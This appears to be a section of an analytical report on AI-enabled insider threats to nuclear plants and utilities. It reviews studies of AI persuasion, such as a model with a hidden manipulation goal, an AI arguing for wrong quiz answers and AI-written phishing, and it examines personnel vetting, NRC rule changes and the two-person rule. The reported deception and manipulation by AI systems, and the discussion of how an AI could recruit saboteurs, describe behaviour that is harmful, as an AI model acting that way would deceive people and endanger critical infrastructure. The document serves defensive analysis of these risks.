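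Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The study had 10,101 participants in total.

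The researchers measured two actions for each of the three subjects. The AI clearly outperformed the cards on only two of the six actions, willingness to sign a petition and investing a small bonus, and on neither action involving supplements. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, raised the share of its policy messages that contained them from 9 percent to 30 percent but did not make it more effective on policy. On supplements, the model reversed more people's preferences when given those instructions. Because the results varied so much across three ordinary subjects, it would be risky to assume that any of them applies to a control room.

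### Steering people to wrong answers

An employee who follows a false instruction has usually accepted a false claim first. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how well an AI can get people to accept a false claim when they have a reason to resist. People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a human or an AI tried to influence their answers. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. On a random half of the questions, the persuader argued for the wrong answer.

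People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. The score fell to 62 percent on questions where a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55 percent where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so the AI lowered scores about twice as much as the humans. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 lowered scores by 17.5 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to follow its advice, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, the share who followed its later advice fell from 73 percent to 61 percent, whereas human persuaders did not lose trust in this way.

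This is mildly encouraging for plants, because operators know their equipment and could catch a false claim about it. Staff would also have many chances to catch a recruiter lying during a long recruitment. But a false work order only has to succeed once. These persuaders also had to lie roughly half the time, while a real deceiver could be honest until the one request that mattered.

### Phishing emails and phone calls

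Phishing trials are more realistic than paid surveys because people receive the messages during an ordinary day. Early trials found AI about as effective as people. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) describes a trial with 9,000 people at a large university in which AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, which first appeared in 2024, that sent personalized emails to 101 people. In both the AI group and the human expert group, 54 percent of recipients clicked, compared with 12 percent of those who received ordinary scam emails. But each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points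 in either direction.

A much larger field experiment, published in 2026, gives a different picture. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute for AI, describes how its researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 people. Phishing Tackle, a security company, reports the click rates:

| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
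| Personalized by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalized by people (100 recipients) | 24.2% |

Here the human writers were better at personalized emails. With only 100 recipients, their true click rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 33 percent, but even the low end is above the AI's rate of about 10 percent. The AI's advantage was cost. At about three cents each, a thousand of its emails would cost $30 and bring in about 100 clicks. A person would need to write about 410 emails to get as many clicks, which would take about 200 hours at half an hour per email. For an attacker who needs one particular operator, the more effective human-written email may be worth the time.

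Some recent studies measured impressions instead of clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people rated AI-written phishing messages with the most personal detail 7.6 points more convincing, on a 100-point scale, than those with the least. They said they would open the link in 37 percent of cases, but people reading a message for a study may not behave as they would at work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written messages with real phishing emails but, for ethical reasons, did not test them on the people they targeted.

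Training may help less than utilities hope. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten mock phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization over eight months. They concluded that neither annual security courses nor training built into the mock phishing exercises helped much. Technical barriers and a habit of confirming unusual requests therefore matter more.

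The evidence on AI phone calls is thinner. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants played company employees who held fictitious sensitive information, and AI callers tried to get it from them. The researchers gave successive groups stronger warnings about revealing information to strangers, but all the callers were AI. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used both human and AI voices, but its recordings contained only the opening of a scam call, with no request to the listener. So neither study shows whether AI callers get more people to comply than human callers do, which is a serious gap because many plants confirm requests by phone.

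### What the participants did not have to risk

Participants in the persuasion experiments could lose at most a small bonus, whereas an employee who knowingly helps a saboteur could lose their career, go to prison or hurt colleagues. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed mainly over how effective AI persuasion would be in high-stakes workplaces.

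Much depends on how these effects carry over to a crime that almost nobody would agree to commit, which the experiments do not show. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would help a saboteur if a human recruiter asked. If AI tripled that rate, as it did with donations, three in 10,000 would help. If AI added 20 percentage points, as it did with petition signatures, a fifth of the workforce would help, which is absurd. The tripling also fits better with the finding that AI mainly moved people who were already sympathetic. It would still matter if AI also let recruiters approach far more people.

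Recruitment also differs from these experiments in how long the AI's influence must last. A donation takes seconds, whereas Wilkinson had months in which to change his mind about bombing Koeberg. An AI recruiter would have to keep renewing its influence as the employee's fear grew. It could talk to the employee daily, but no experiment has tested whether repeated conversations can keep someone committed to a risky act.

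Plant staff also see themselves as people who keep the plant safe. Sabotage would contradict that self-image and what an operator has spent years learning to do, in a way that signing a petition against child poverty does not. This self-image probably protects against an open request to cause damage, but it could help a recruiter who presented the act as a duty, for example by asking a worried engineer to leak documents about a supposed safety cover-up.

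The experiments also made it hard for participants to consult anyone else. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, so that nobody could discover that the charities were invented. Such rules make sense in research, but they remove one of the best defenses in a workplace, where an operator can ask the person at the next desk. A deceived insider may have no reason to keep quiet, although a recruited insider has a strong one, and a recruiter would encourage secrecy.

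Most of this gap concerns recruitment, because fear of prison and professional pride do not hold back a deceived employee. The quiz and phishing results therefore apply to deceived insiders much better than the donation results apply to recruited ones.

### Attachment to a chatbot

Emotional attachment could narrow the gap, because people do things for someone they care about that they would not do for a stranger. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend people by text for weeks and then persuade them to put money into fake investments. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so attachment to someone they have met only online can lead people into very costly acts. But the victims think they are making money, so the scams are not evidence that they would knowingly commit a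 crime for their new friend.

To test whether an AI could build the same trust, the researchers had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

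Those numbers are small, and the comparison was not entirely fair because the partners recommended different apps and the humans had only six hours of training and no professional scamming experience. The result is still notable because trust in the AI grew over a week, while in the quiz experiments its influence declined within ten questions. A likely reason is that the quiz takers could catch the AI in a lie, whereas the volunteers had little to check beyond whether their partner was real.

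From late 2024 onward, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam organizations about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. But the organizations left the last stage, getting the money, to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of effort. A recruiter of plant staff might divide the work the same way, with an AI keeping up many friendships and a human making the request.

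The best-known court case in which a chatbot encouraged a serious crime is Jaswant Singh Chail's. On Christmas Day 2021 Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the app Replika and regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

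The Chail case shows that a chatbot can encourage a lonely person who is planning violence, and the chatbot may have strengthened his resolve. The case is weak evidence that a chatbot could recruit a plant operator, because Chail had the idea before he created the companion and the judge found that he had become psychotic. The court did not have to decide whether he would have gone ahead without the chatbot. He had earlier applied, unsuccessfully, for military and police jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. Personnel screening at a plant would have a reasonable chance of detecting someone so unwell, but it might miss an employee who was only lonely.

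### An experiment that would ask for more

Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so nobody can directly test whether an AI could recruit a saboteur. Researchers could still study acts much closer to sabotage than donating £1.

Researchers could recruit working operators and technicians who agree in advance that someone may try to deceive them during the next two months, without knowing when or how. Each participant would play an employee of an invented utility, with made-up secrets and a training simulator in place of real equipment. The researchers would randomly assign either a trained human or an AI to befriend each participant and then make a series of requests. Some requests would be false but look routine. Others would openly ask the participant to break the invented company's rules, at the risk of losing a real bonus of several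 hundred dollars if caught. Half the participants could consult a colleague at any time.

The researchers would mainly measure how many people complied, how many reported the approach and how quickly, and how much the colleague helped. If 5 percent complied with the human and 15 percent with the AI, they would need about 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is many more than the 22 in the week-long texting study, but far fewer than in the opinion experiments.

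Gressel and colleagues used several safeguards that would suit this design. They screened out people in severe distress, reviewed the conversations twice a day, set rules for stopping, and told everyone the truth at the end. Operators would also need a guarantee that their real employers would never see individual results, because those who failed the test could lose their jobs.

The findings on deception would apply fairly directly to real plants, though participants who expected a trick would be more alert than usual. The findings on knowing rule-breaking would be harder to interpret because people might break an invented company's rules for fun, so a high rate would not mean they would betray a real employer. A very low rate would be more informative, since people who refuse when they have only a bonus to lose are unlikely to agree when they could go to prison.

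## Vetting: US nuclear access authorization and the 2026 proposal to revise it

The persuasion experiments mostly recruited members of the public, but a nuclear plant can turn away anyone it does not trust. In the United States, access authorization is the set of checks a person must pass, and keep passing, to enter sensitive parts of a nuclear plant unescorted. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed relaxing several of these checks.

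### From application to unescorted access

The current federal rule, 10 CFR 73.56 (*Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, eCFR), applies to anyone who will work unescorted in a plant's protected area, roughly the part inside the security fence, or in its vital areas, which hold the most important safety equipment. It also applies to people who could affect the plant's safety or security through a computer, even remotely.

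Suppose a technician applies for a first job at a plant. The technician must consent in writing and disclose their personal history, and the plant can reject them for refusing or for giving false information. The plant, or a contractor working for it, then makes these checks:

1. Identity: staff confirm that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant, check a foreign national's immigration status, and see whether the fingerprint results match the claimed identity.
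2. Employment: they contact employers from the past three years, including every employer from the last 12 months, and ask why each job ended. They also find out what the applicant did while unemployed.
3. Credit: they review the full credit history for signs of fraud as well as debt.
4. References: they ask about the applicant's reputation, but not from close relatives or anyone in the same household.
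5. Criminal record: they evaluate the whole record, which they obtain using the applicant's fingerprints.
6. Psychological assessment: the applicant takes a standardized test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores raise concern. Reactor operators, armed guards, network administrators and others in critical jobs always have the interview.
7. Drugs and alcohol: the applicant takes tests under separate fitness-for-duty rules.

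The technician also has to pass an exam on behavioral observation. A reviewing official at the plant then decides whether to grant access. The official can reject someone early but cannot approve anyone until all the information has arrived. The rule sets no maximum debt and no list of disqualifying crimes, so the decision depends heavily on the official's judgment. Rejected applicants can ask for an internal review. Until they pass the full vetting process, no other US nuclear plant may let them in, even with an escort.

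After hiring someone, the plant repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years. People in critical jobs have these checks every three years and a new psychological assessment every five. Supervisors review each employee annually. Employees must promptly report an arrest or criminal charge, and the reviewing official has to reconsider their access the same day. Managers reapprove the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days.

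According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization*, the Commission put more emphasis on trustworthiness after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and last revised the rule in 2009. Between 2001 and 2009, Sharif Mobley, who was later arrested in Yemen over alleged al-Qaeda links, had unescorted access at five plants. The checks may have had nothing to find, since credit reports and criminal records do not include talk of holy war.

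*Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) cites a Commission presentation showing that 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests in 2025, the most in five years. Plants also caught a record 293 workers trying to cheat. These are probably among the 1,174, because the Commission says cheating makes up 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year. The rise does not necessarily mean more workers are using drugs, since a 2022 rule added several drugs to the tests. There seem to be no public figures on how many people plants reject over identity, debt or a criminal record, so it is hard to judge how much those checks achieve.

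### Power companies and water utilities

Most of the power grid operates under a much less strict rule. CIP-004, a mandatory standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, applies to people with a login or unescorted physical access to the grid's more important control systems. Their employer must confirm their identity, check seven years of criminal history, and repeat the assessment at least every seven years. The standard doesn't require a credit check, a psychological assessment, drug tests or calls to former employers, though a company can add any of these. Each company sets its own criteria for rejecting people. Many smaller power plants have only systems classed as low impact, and the background checks don't apply to those.

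No general federal rule requires background checks for water utility staff. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including deliberate harm, and to review the assessment every five years. It leaves employee screening to the utility and to state or local rules. The manager of a small waterworks may know every employee personally but have few ways to check a contractor.

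An applicant rejected by a nuclear plant over unexplained debts could therefore find work at another kind of utility that never asks about debt. A recruiter who can easily approach thousands of people would have reason to look for recruits at such utilities first, though the damage an employee could do there would be different and often smaller.

### What the Commission proposed

The proposal, called "Modernizing Security Requirements", follows a May 2025 executive order from President Trump that told the Commission to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) published it on June 26 and took comments until July 27. These are the main changes to vetting:

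| Check | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Plants must validate Social Security numbers and foreign nationals' immigration status | No prescribed methods in the rule; non-binding guidance keeps some of them |
| Credit history | At hiring, then every five years (three for critical jobs) | At hiring only |
| Criminal record | At hiring, then every five years (three for critical jobs) | Less frequent repeats for plants that join a continuous alert service |
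| Supervisor's review | Every year for everyone | Every year only for people whose supervisor sees too little of them to form an opinion |
| Audits of the vetting program | Every 24 months, or 12 for contractors' services | Every 36 months, or 24 for contractors' services |
| Random drug and alcohol tests | 50 percent a year | 25 percent for most of a plant's own employees, 50 percent for everyone else |
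| New plants | Full vetting before nuclear fuel arrives | Full vetting before the fuel goes into the reactor |

The alert service would work like the FBI's Rap Back, which automatically notifies an employer of new criminal activity by anyone whose fingerprints the employer has submitted. This could be a real improvement, because under the current schedule a plant might not find out for years if an employee hides an arrest.

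Some reactor designs would get more relief if the owner showed that no attack the plant must plan for could release more radiation than a set limit, even if operators and guards did nothing. These plants could skip psychological assessments and replace full behavioral observation training with brief guidance on reporting questionable behavior. This makes sense for preventing a radiation release, the main purpose of the Commission's rules. But an insider could still cut off the plant's electricity or wreck expensive equipment, and the owner would have to decide whether to screen for that.

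Another proposal, from May 2026, would create separate drug-testing and fatigue rules for microreactors and similar low-risk plants. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these plants could use hair tests and walk-through drug screening, and some could design their own fitness-for-duty programs if they showed that operator or maintenance errors could not cause more than a small radiation dose.

### Reasons, savings and objections

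In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The Commission estimates that the whole package, most of which has nothing to do with vetting, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. The annual savings would be about $45 million to $52 million, or roughly half a million dollars for each of the country's 95 or so reactors, and nearly all of the money would go to the industry. The Commission gives no separate total for the vetting changes, so it is impossible to say how much dropping any one check would save.

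The evidence for the changes varies in quality. The Commission bases the cut in random testing on about 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plants' own employees, and the employees rarely tried to cheat. For repeat credit checks, the Commission says only that experience has shown they add little, and that criminal history updates and behavioral observation identify problems better. It doesn't report how many problems the repeat checks found.

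The Commission wants to give plants more flexibility in verifying identity, and notes that they would still send information about the people they vet to the FBI's Threat Screening Center. Morgan Lewis' *Industry Responds to NRC’s Draft Guidance on True Identity Verification Requirements* (2020) describes an earlier industry objection to this part of the process, that the officials who decide on access are not experts in who may legally work in the United States.

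Part of the proposal would make vetting stricter. Plants could use saliva instead of urine for all drug tests. Staff can watch a person give a saliva sample, which makes cheating harder.

The best-known criticism of the proposal is about guards. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the Commission wants to save reactor owners money at the expense of security. The group objects to letting plants rely on local police instead of their own armed force, and to a new protection goal that would tolerate a larger radiation release than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. These objections are serious, but they concern armed attacks from outside and have little bearing on whether a plant hires or keeps the wrong person.

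The criticism Moltzen reports bears more directly on vetting. New York State told the Commission that the agency had not provided a substantive analysis to justify halving random tests, and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers also objected. Moltzen describes a reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who took a random test in July 2025 and performed licensed duties two days later. The test came back positive for cocaine 11 days after he took it, although no supervisor had seen a reason to test him. The case shows that random tests can catch drug use that colleagues miss, but it is weaker evidence against the proposal because licensed operators would stay at the 50 percent rate.

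Cutting the random testing rate from 50 to 25 percent would eliminate an estimated 12,600 tests a year, which implies that the change affects about 50,000 employees. At the 50 percent rate, the number of tests each year equals half the number of workers, but some workers are picked more than once, so only about 39 percent are tested in a given year. At 25 percent, about 22 percent would be. An employee's chance of going three years without a random test would rise from 22 percent to 47 percent.

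The changes to identity and credit checks seem to have received much less public attention, although they matter more for the kinds of recruitment and false identity that AI could make easier.

### Fewer inspections, and no final rule yet

In April 2026 the Commission approved a plan to change how it inspects these programs. It will retire 8 of its 11 security inspection procedures, including "Access Authorization" and "Fitness-for-Duty Program". Two broader procedures will cover the parts that matter most for risk, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two.

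The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that security inspections had already fallen from 180 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. A lapse in government funding had interrupted the work, so the decline doesn't show a deliberate reduction.

The Commission does not seem to have issued a final version of the vetting changes by early December 2026. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order. The existing checks therefore appear to remain in force. Under the Commission's proposed timetable, a final rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and compliance would be required 180 days after publication.

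Each change looks modest, but several rely on coworkers and supervisors to notice changes in behavior. The Commission would drop repeat credit checks partly because behavioral observation works better. It would also drop many annual supervisor reviews because supervisors already observe their staff, and it would audit the whole program less often. Plants lose little if coworkers and supervisors observe well, but if they don't, fewer checks would remain to reveal the problem. The Commission's inspectors will also no longer have a separate procedure for access authorization. The Commission could reduce this risk by asking plants, before it drops a check, to report how often that check led them to withdraw someone's access.

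### Applicants who are not who they say they are

North Korean remote workers have severely tested identity checks at ordinary companies. North Korea places them in technology jobs abroad under false names, mainly to earn money. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the company laptops in her home so the workers would seem to be in the United States.

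AI has made the deception easier. In TechRadar's interview *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*, Steve Povolny, an executive at the security company Exabeam, describes a man linked to North Korea who applied to the company under the name Trevor Rothluebber. He passed a technical interview, a video interview, a background check and a right-to-work check. He used a stolen identity, false references and a driver's license that Povolny believes was either AI-generated or badly altered. Exabeam hired him even though the interviewers suspected that AI was helping him answer their questions.

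Exabeam caught him when he first logged in, because his username matched one already associated with North Korean operatives. Staff isolated his laptop before he could do real damage. Exabeam sells software that detects this kind of activity, so Povolny has an interest in arguing that hiring checks fail and monitoring works. But admitting that it hired an impostor also reflects poorly on a security company.

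A stolen identity can pass checks based only on records, because the Social Security number is genuine and the clean record belongs to a real person. A nuclear plant makes many of the same checks, and a false reference could also fool its staff, but the plant differs mainly in requiring applicants to appear in person.

An applicant cannot hide a criminal record from a fingerprint check by using someone else's name. The check is less useful for proving who the applicant is. A mismatch may reveal the fraud if the owner of the stolen identity has fingerprints on file, but if neither person does, the plant learns only that the applicant has no known record.

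Physical presence is probably the bigger obstacle. A technician has to give a sample for a drug test, wear a photo badge and work beside the same people every day. An operator must also see a psychologist or psychiatrist for an interview. Chapman could look after a worker's laptop, but an accomplice who gave the fingerprints, took the drug test and came to work at a plant would be the insider. AI can help a small group prepare dozens of false applications at once, but each job at a plant still requires a real person willing to risk arrest in the US. Povolny expects sensitive jobs to require in-person interviews within a couple of years.

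Vetting is weaker for people who work on a plant's systems remotely. The access rule covers those who could affect safety or security, but its fingerprint requirement applies mainly to people who will enter the site unescorted. A plant could close much of this gap by taking fingerprints and checking identity documents in person before giving anyone remote access. Remote contractors at other power companies and at water utilities may face checks no stronger than Exabeam's, and so may employees of software suppliers, whose updates a plant is likely to trust.

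The proposed change to identity checks would matter most for remote staff. Its flexibility could let a plant replace a weak check with a better one, such as an in-person meeting, or with a cheaper one. The FBI's screening might not help if an applicant uses the name of someone with a clean record. The Commission could remove the detailed methods and still require an in-person identity check for everyone the rule covers.

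The North Korean cases show that AI-assisted applicants can get past ordinary hiring checks, but none shows any sign of an attempt to sabotage a plant. An intelligence service that wanted a saboteur in a control room might do better to recruit someone who had already passed vetting.

### Debt, later approaches and deception

The initial check is good at finding applicants who already have large debts, a criminal record or a history of dismissals. These are relevant to recruitment because money was the most common motive in the nuclear and espionage cases that Camp and Williams studied. Vetting is much weaker at detecting ideological motives. The Commission's criteria for security guards state that they do not authorize a plant to investigate anyone's political or religious beliefs. There are good reasons for that limit, but a plant may therefore learn about an employee's extremism only if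 it affects their behavior.

Vetting that removes only some of the willing employees also makes recruitment harder. If one employee in 1,000 would agree to help, a recruiter needs to approach about 700 people for an even chance of finding one. If better vetting cuts the share to one in 2,000, the recruiter needs to approach about 1,400. Those extra approaches can help a utility discover the campaign, even if it never identifies a recruit. Even if only 0.5 percent of employees would report an approach, the chance that nobody does falls from about 3 percent to 0.1 percent.

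An attempt to recruit an employee after hiring leaves nothing in the records that a plant checks. A conversation on a messaging app does not affect a credit score, and a criminal records check usually comes before any arrest for selling a document. Credit reports show debts but not income, so an employee who used the money to pay off a loan would look more reliable.

Periodic credit checks can also come too late. If a recruiter contacts an employee three months after the employee's finances collapse, a check every five years has only a 5 percent chance of falling between the two events, and one every three years has an 8 percent chance. This supports the Commission's view that repeat checks add little, but the better response may be more frequent checks, or continuous alerts like those it favors for arrests. Most employees with money trouble will never betray anyone, so the plant would probably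 do more good by helping them with their debts than by suspending them.

Vetting does not directly protect staff against deception, and a strict program could make deception slightly easier if staff assume that any request that appears to come from a vetted colleague is safe.

The access rule requires a monthly review of the vital-area list to remove people who no longer need to enter, whether or not they are trustworthy. This helps because it leaves fewer employees worth deceiving or recruiting. The Commission would allow less frequent reviews at plants that join the criminal alert service. That is hard to justify, because an arrest alert doesn't show whether someone still needs access. A plant could join the service and still review the list every month.

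## The two-person rule, from nuclear weapons to control rooms

Vetting leaves some unreliable people in sensitive jobs, and it cannot stop a reliable employee from believing a lie. The two-person rule limits what either employee can do alone by requiring a second qualified person for sensitive acts. The US armed forces apply a very strict version to nuclear weapons. Civilian plants use looser versions for some tasks and leave many others to one person.

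### The rule for nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear weapon safety, sets five conditions for each member of a pair. Each must have passed a reliability screening, finished training and received orders to do the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. A guard who watches a technician open a panel can't do much to prevent tampering without knowing whether the panel should be open. Whoever notices a wrong act must stop it immediately and report it. The Air Force also designates "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. If one person alone in such a zone had an opportunity to tamper with something, that counts as a violation even if nothing happened. Anyone who doesn't qualify as a member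 of a pair can enter only with two people who do.

Equipment can enforce part of the rule. Missile crews must turn two launch keys within a short time of each other, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. This ensures that two people take part, but not that the second person thinks about what they are doing.

### Personnel reliability programs

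Pairing people works better if both are reliable, and personnel reliability programs are meant to ensure that they are. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the American version. An official in the unit decides whether to certify someone, after a background investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, and a personal interview. Drug tests are mandatory, and the background investigation is repeated every five years. Everyone in the program must report anything that could affect their own reliability or a colleague's. The official can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year. Removing someone requires a more senior official's approval, but the first official's loss of confidence in the person is sufficient grounds.

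The best public figures on removals are old, covering 1975 to 1990. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles Defense Department data showing that the program covered 119,625 people in 1975 and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. In 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900, or 2.9 percent. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the roughly 66,000 removals over the whole period, and alcohol for 11 percent. Abrams thinks the rate fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981.

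By the end of 2016 the program covered only 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Another 36,464 people in the Air Force's security forces came under a separate reliability program, so the drop since 1990 is smaller than it looks. Recent removal totals do not seem to be public.

The removal rate shows that commanders were using the program, but not how many dangerous people they missed. Abrams concluded from the 1990 figures that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. The figures don't support that conclusion, because they count removals over a whole year and include people who were merely negligent or had a poor attitude. They also leave out everyone whose problems nobody noticed.

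Four violent incidents linked to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State show that the program missed people. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. That summer a missile technician murdered an elderly couple, and a commander who had once led a submarine group at the base stabbed two people to death. In January 1990 another missile technician killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, then himself. All four men had passed the reliability screening. The Marine had talked about suicide, and people knew that the second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody told their superiors. Abrams reports no weapon tampering in any of the four cases.

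More paperwork may not solve this. According to GAO, two reviews in 2014 found the military's reliability programs overly complex and burdensome. Frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more focused on passing them than on making sure people were reliable.

Pairing provides some protection when screening fails. If 3 percent of certified people were unreliable, and their problems were unrelated, both members of a random pair would be unreliable about once in 1,100 pairings. The military also forbids pairing two people who have only interim certification, which they can receive before their background investigation is complete. This prevents the same gap in vetting from affecting both members of a pair.

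### Where civilian plants use a second person

Whenever a US power reactor is running, federal rules require a licensed senior operator in the control room and another licensed operator at the controls. A second qualified person is therefore always nearby, but the rules do not require both to take part in every action.

Plant procedures add two types of check for important work. In concurrent verification, a second person confirms each step before the first person takes it. In independent verification, the second person checks the result separately, for example by confirming that a maintenance crew has returned a valve to its correct position. Much routine work has neither check. Field operators on rounds and engineers logged in to office computers often work alone.

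Other utilities usually have fewer staff available. At a small waterworks, one operator may run the whole plant during the day, with nobody there at night. Operators on the North American grid must repeat a spoken operating instruction back to the sender, who confirms that the repetition is correct. This catches misunderstandings, but not a false instruction that the operator repeats correctly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), a voluntary guide for nuclear plants, focuses largely on detecting tampering. It advises plants to train operators to recognize the signs and to check vulnerable equipment during their rounds on each shift. It also advises having armed officers patrol important equipment at random times. A plant can use cameras or sensors instead if they alert the response force quickly. The guide recommends that patrols and surveillance notify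 at least two members of that force, so that one inattentive or dishonest guard cannot suppress an alarm.

These measures would help against someone who damages a pump and walks away. They would do less against a deceived operator, who might follow an apparently valid work order and change a setting through the normal controls, leaving no sign of tampering on the equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a revision of the guide among the documents accompanying the Commission's June proposal on security rules, so the guide's advice may change.

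### When both people fail together

A simple formula shows how much a second person helps. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of failing to catch a wrong instruction, and a share *b* of those failures has a cause that affects both people. The chance that both fail is about:

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Reliability engineers use a similar calculation for backup pumps and valves. If each person fails 1 percent of the time, the results are:

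| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both people fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | about 1 in 930 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

These inputs are illustrative, and there seem to be no good measurements of *b* for plant crews facing deliberate deception. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Even if only a tenth of failures have a common cause, the pair is more than ten times as likely to fail as two independent people.

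If a common cause accounts for 10 percent of failures, adding a third person lowers the chance that everyone fails only from about 1 in 930 to 1 in 1,000, because the common cause defeats all three people. Keeping the pair but cutting the common-cause share to 1 percent lowers that chance to about 1 in 5,050. A plant that already pairs its staff would therefore usually gain more by making the second person more independent than by adding a third.

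Some common causes do not involve an attacker. Two people on the same uneventful night shift are likely to get tired and bored together. Dumas (2023), in *Human Fallibility*, notes that American veterans of the Vietnam War often gave boredom as their main reason for using drugs. A sailor who steered an aircraft carrier claimed to have taken LSD almost every day on duty to get through eight-hour shifts. If one member of a pair falls asleep, the other is working alone. Chatham House, a British think tank, mentions a US officer caught asleep in 2013 with a door open, in breach of the rules on handling nuclear weapons.

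### Recruiting the second person

The two-person rule is strongest against a recruited insider, because that person needs an accomplice. Suppose a plant has 50 people qualified for a sensitive task, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a saboteur. The chance that at least one is willing is 4.9 percent, but the chance that at least two are willing is only about 0.1 percent, and those two would also have to work the same shift.

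An insider risks exposure each time they ask a colleague to be an accomplice. If the insider chooses carefully, perhaps one colleague in 20 would agree. If 30 percent of those who refuse report the request, the insider has about a 15 percent chance of finding an accomplice before somebody reports it. If only 5 percent do, the chance rises to 51 percent. The two-person rule protects a plant much better if employees are willing to report one another.

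Employees sometimes conspire. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes a 1990 study of 62 insider crimes outside the nuclear industry. Money was the motive for 92 percent of insiders who conspired with other insiders, compared with 68 percent of those who acted alone. This suggests a recruiter with enough money could sometimes bribe two people, though the study does not show how often anyone tried and failed.

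The calculation above also assumes that one employee's willingness does not depend on another's. That assumption fails if two friends are angry about the same pay cut. Rotating partners helps, because an insider who has recruited a friend cannot count on working with that friend on the right day.

An AI recruiter could approach both members of a pair separately, so that neither had to risk asking the other. This would remove the chance of one member reporting the other's request, but it would give both a chance to report the recruiter. The recruiter would also have to persuade two people to commit a serious crime with a colleague whose loyalty they could not easily check.

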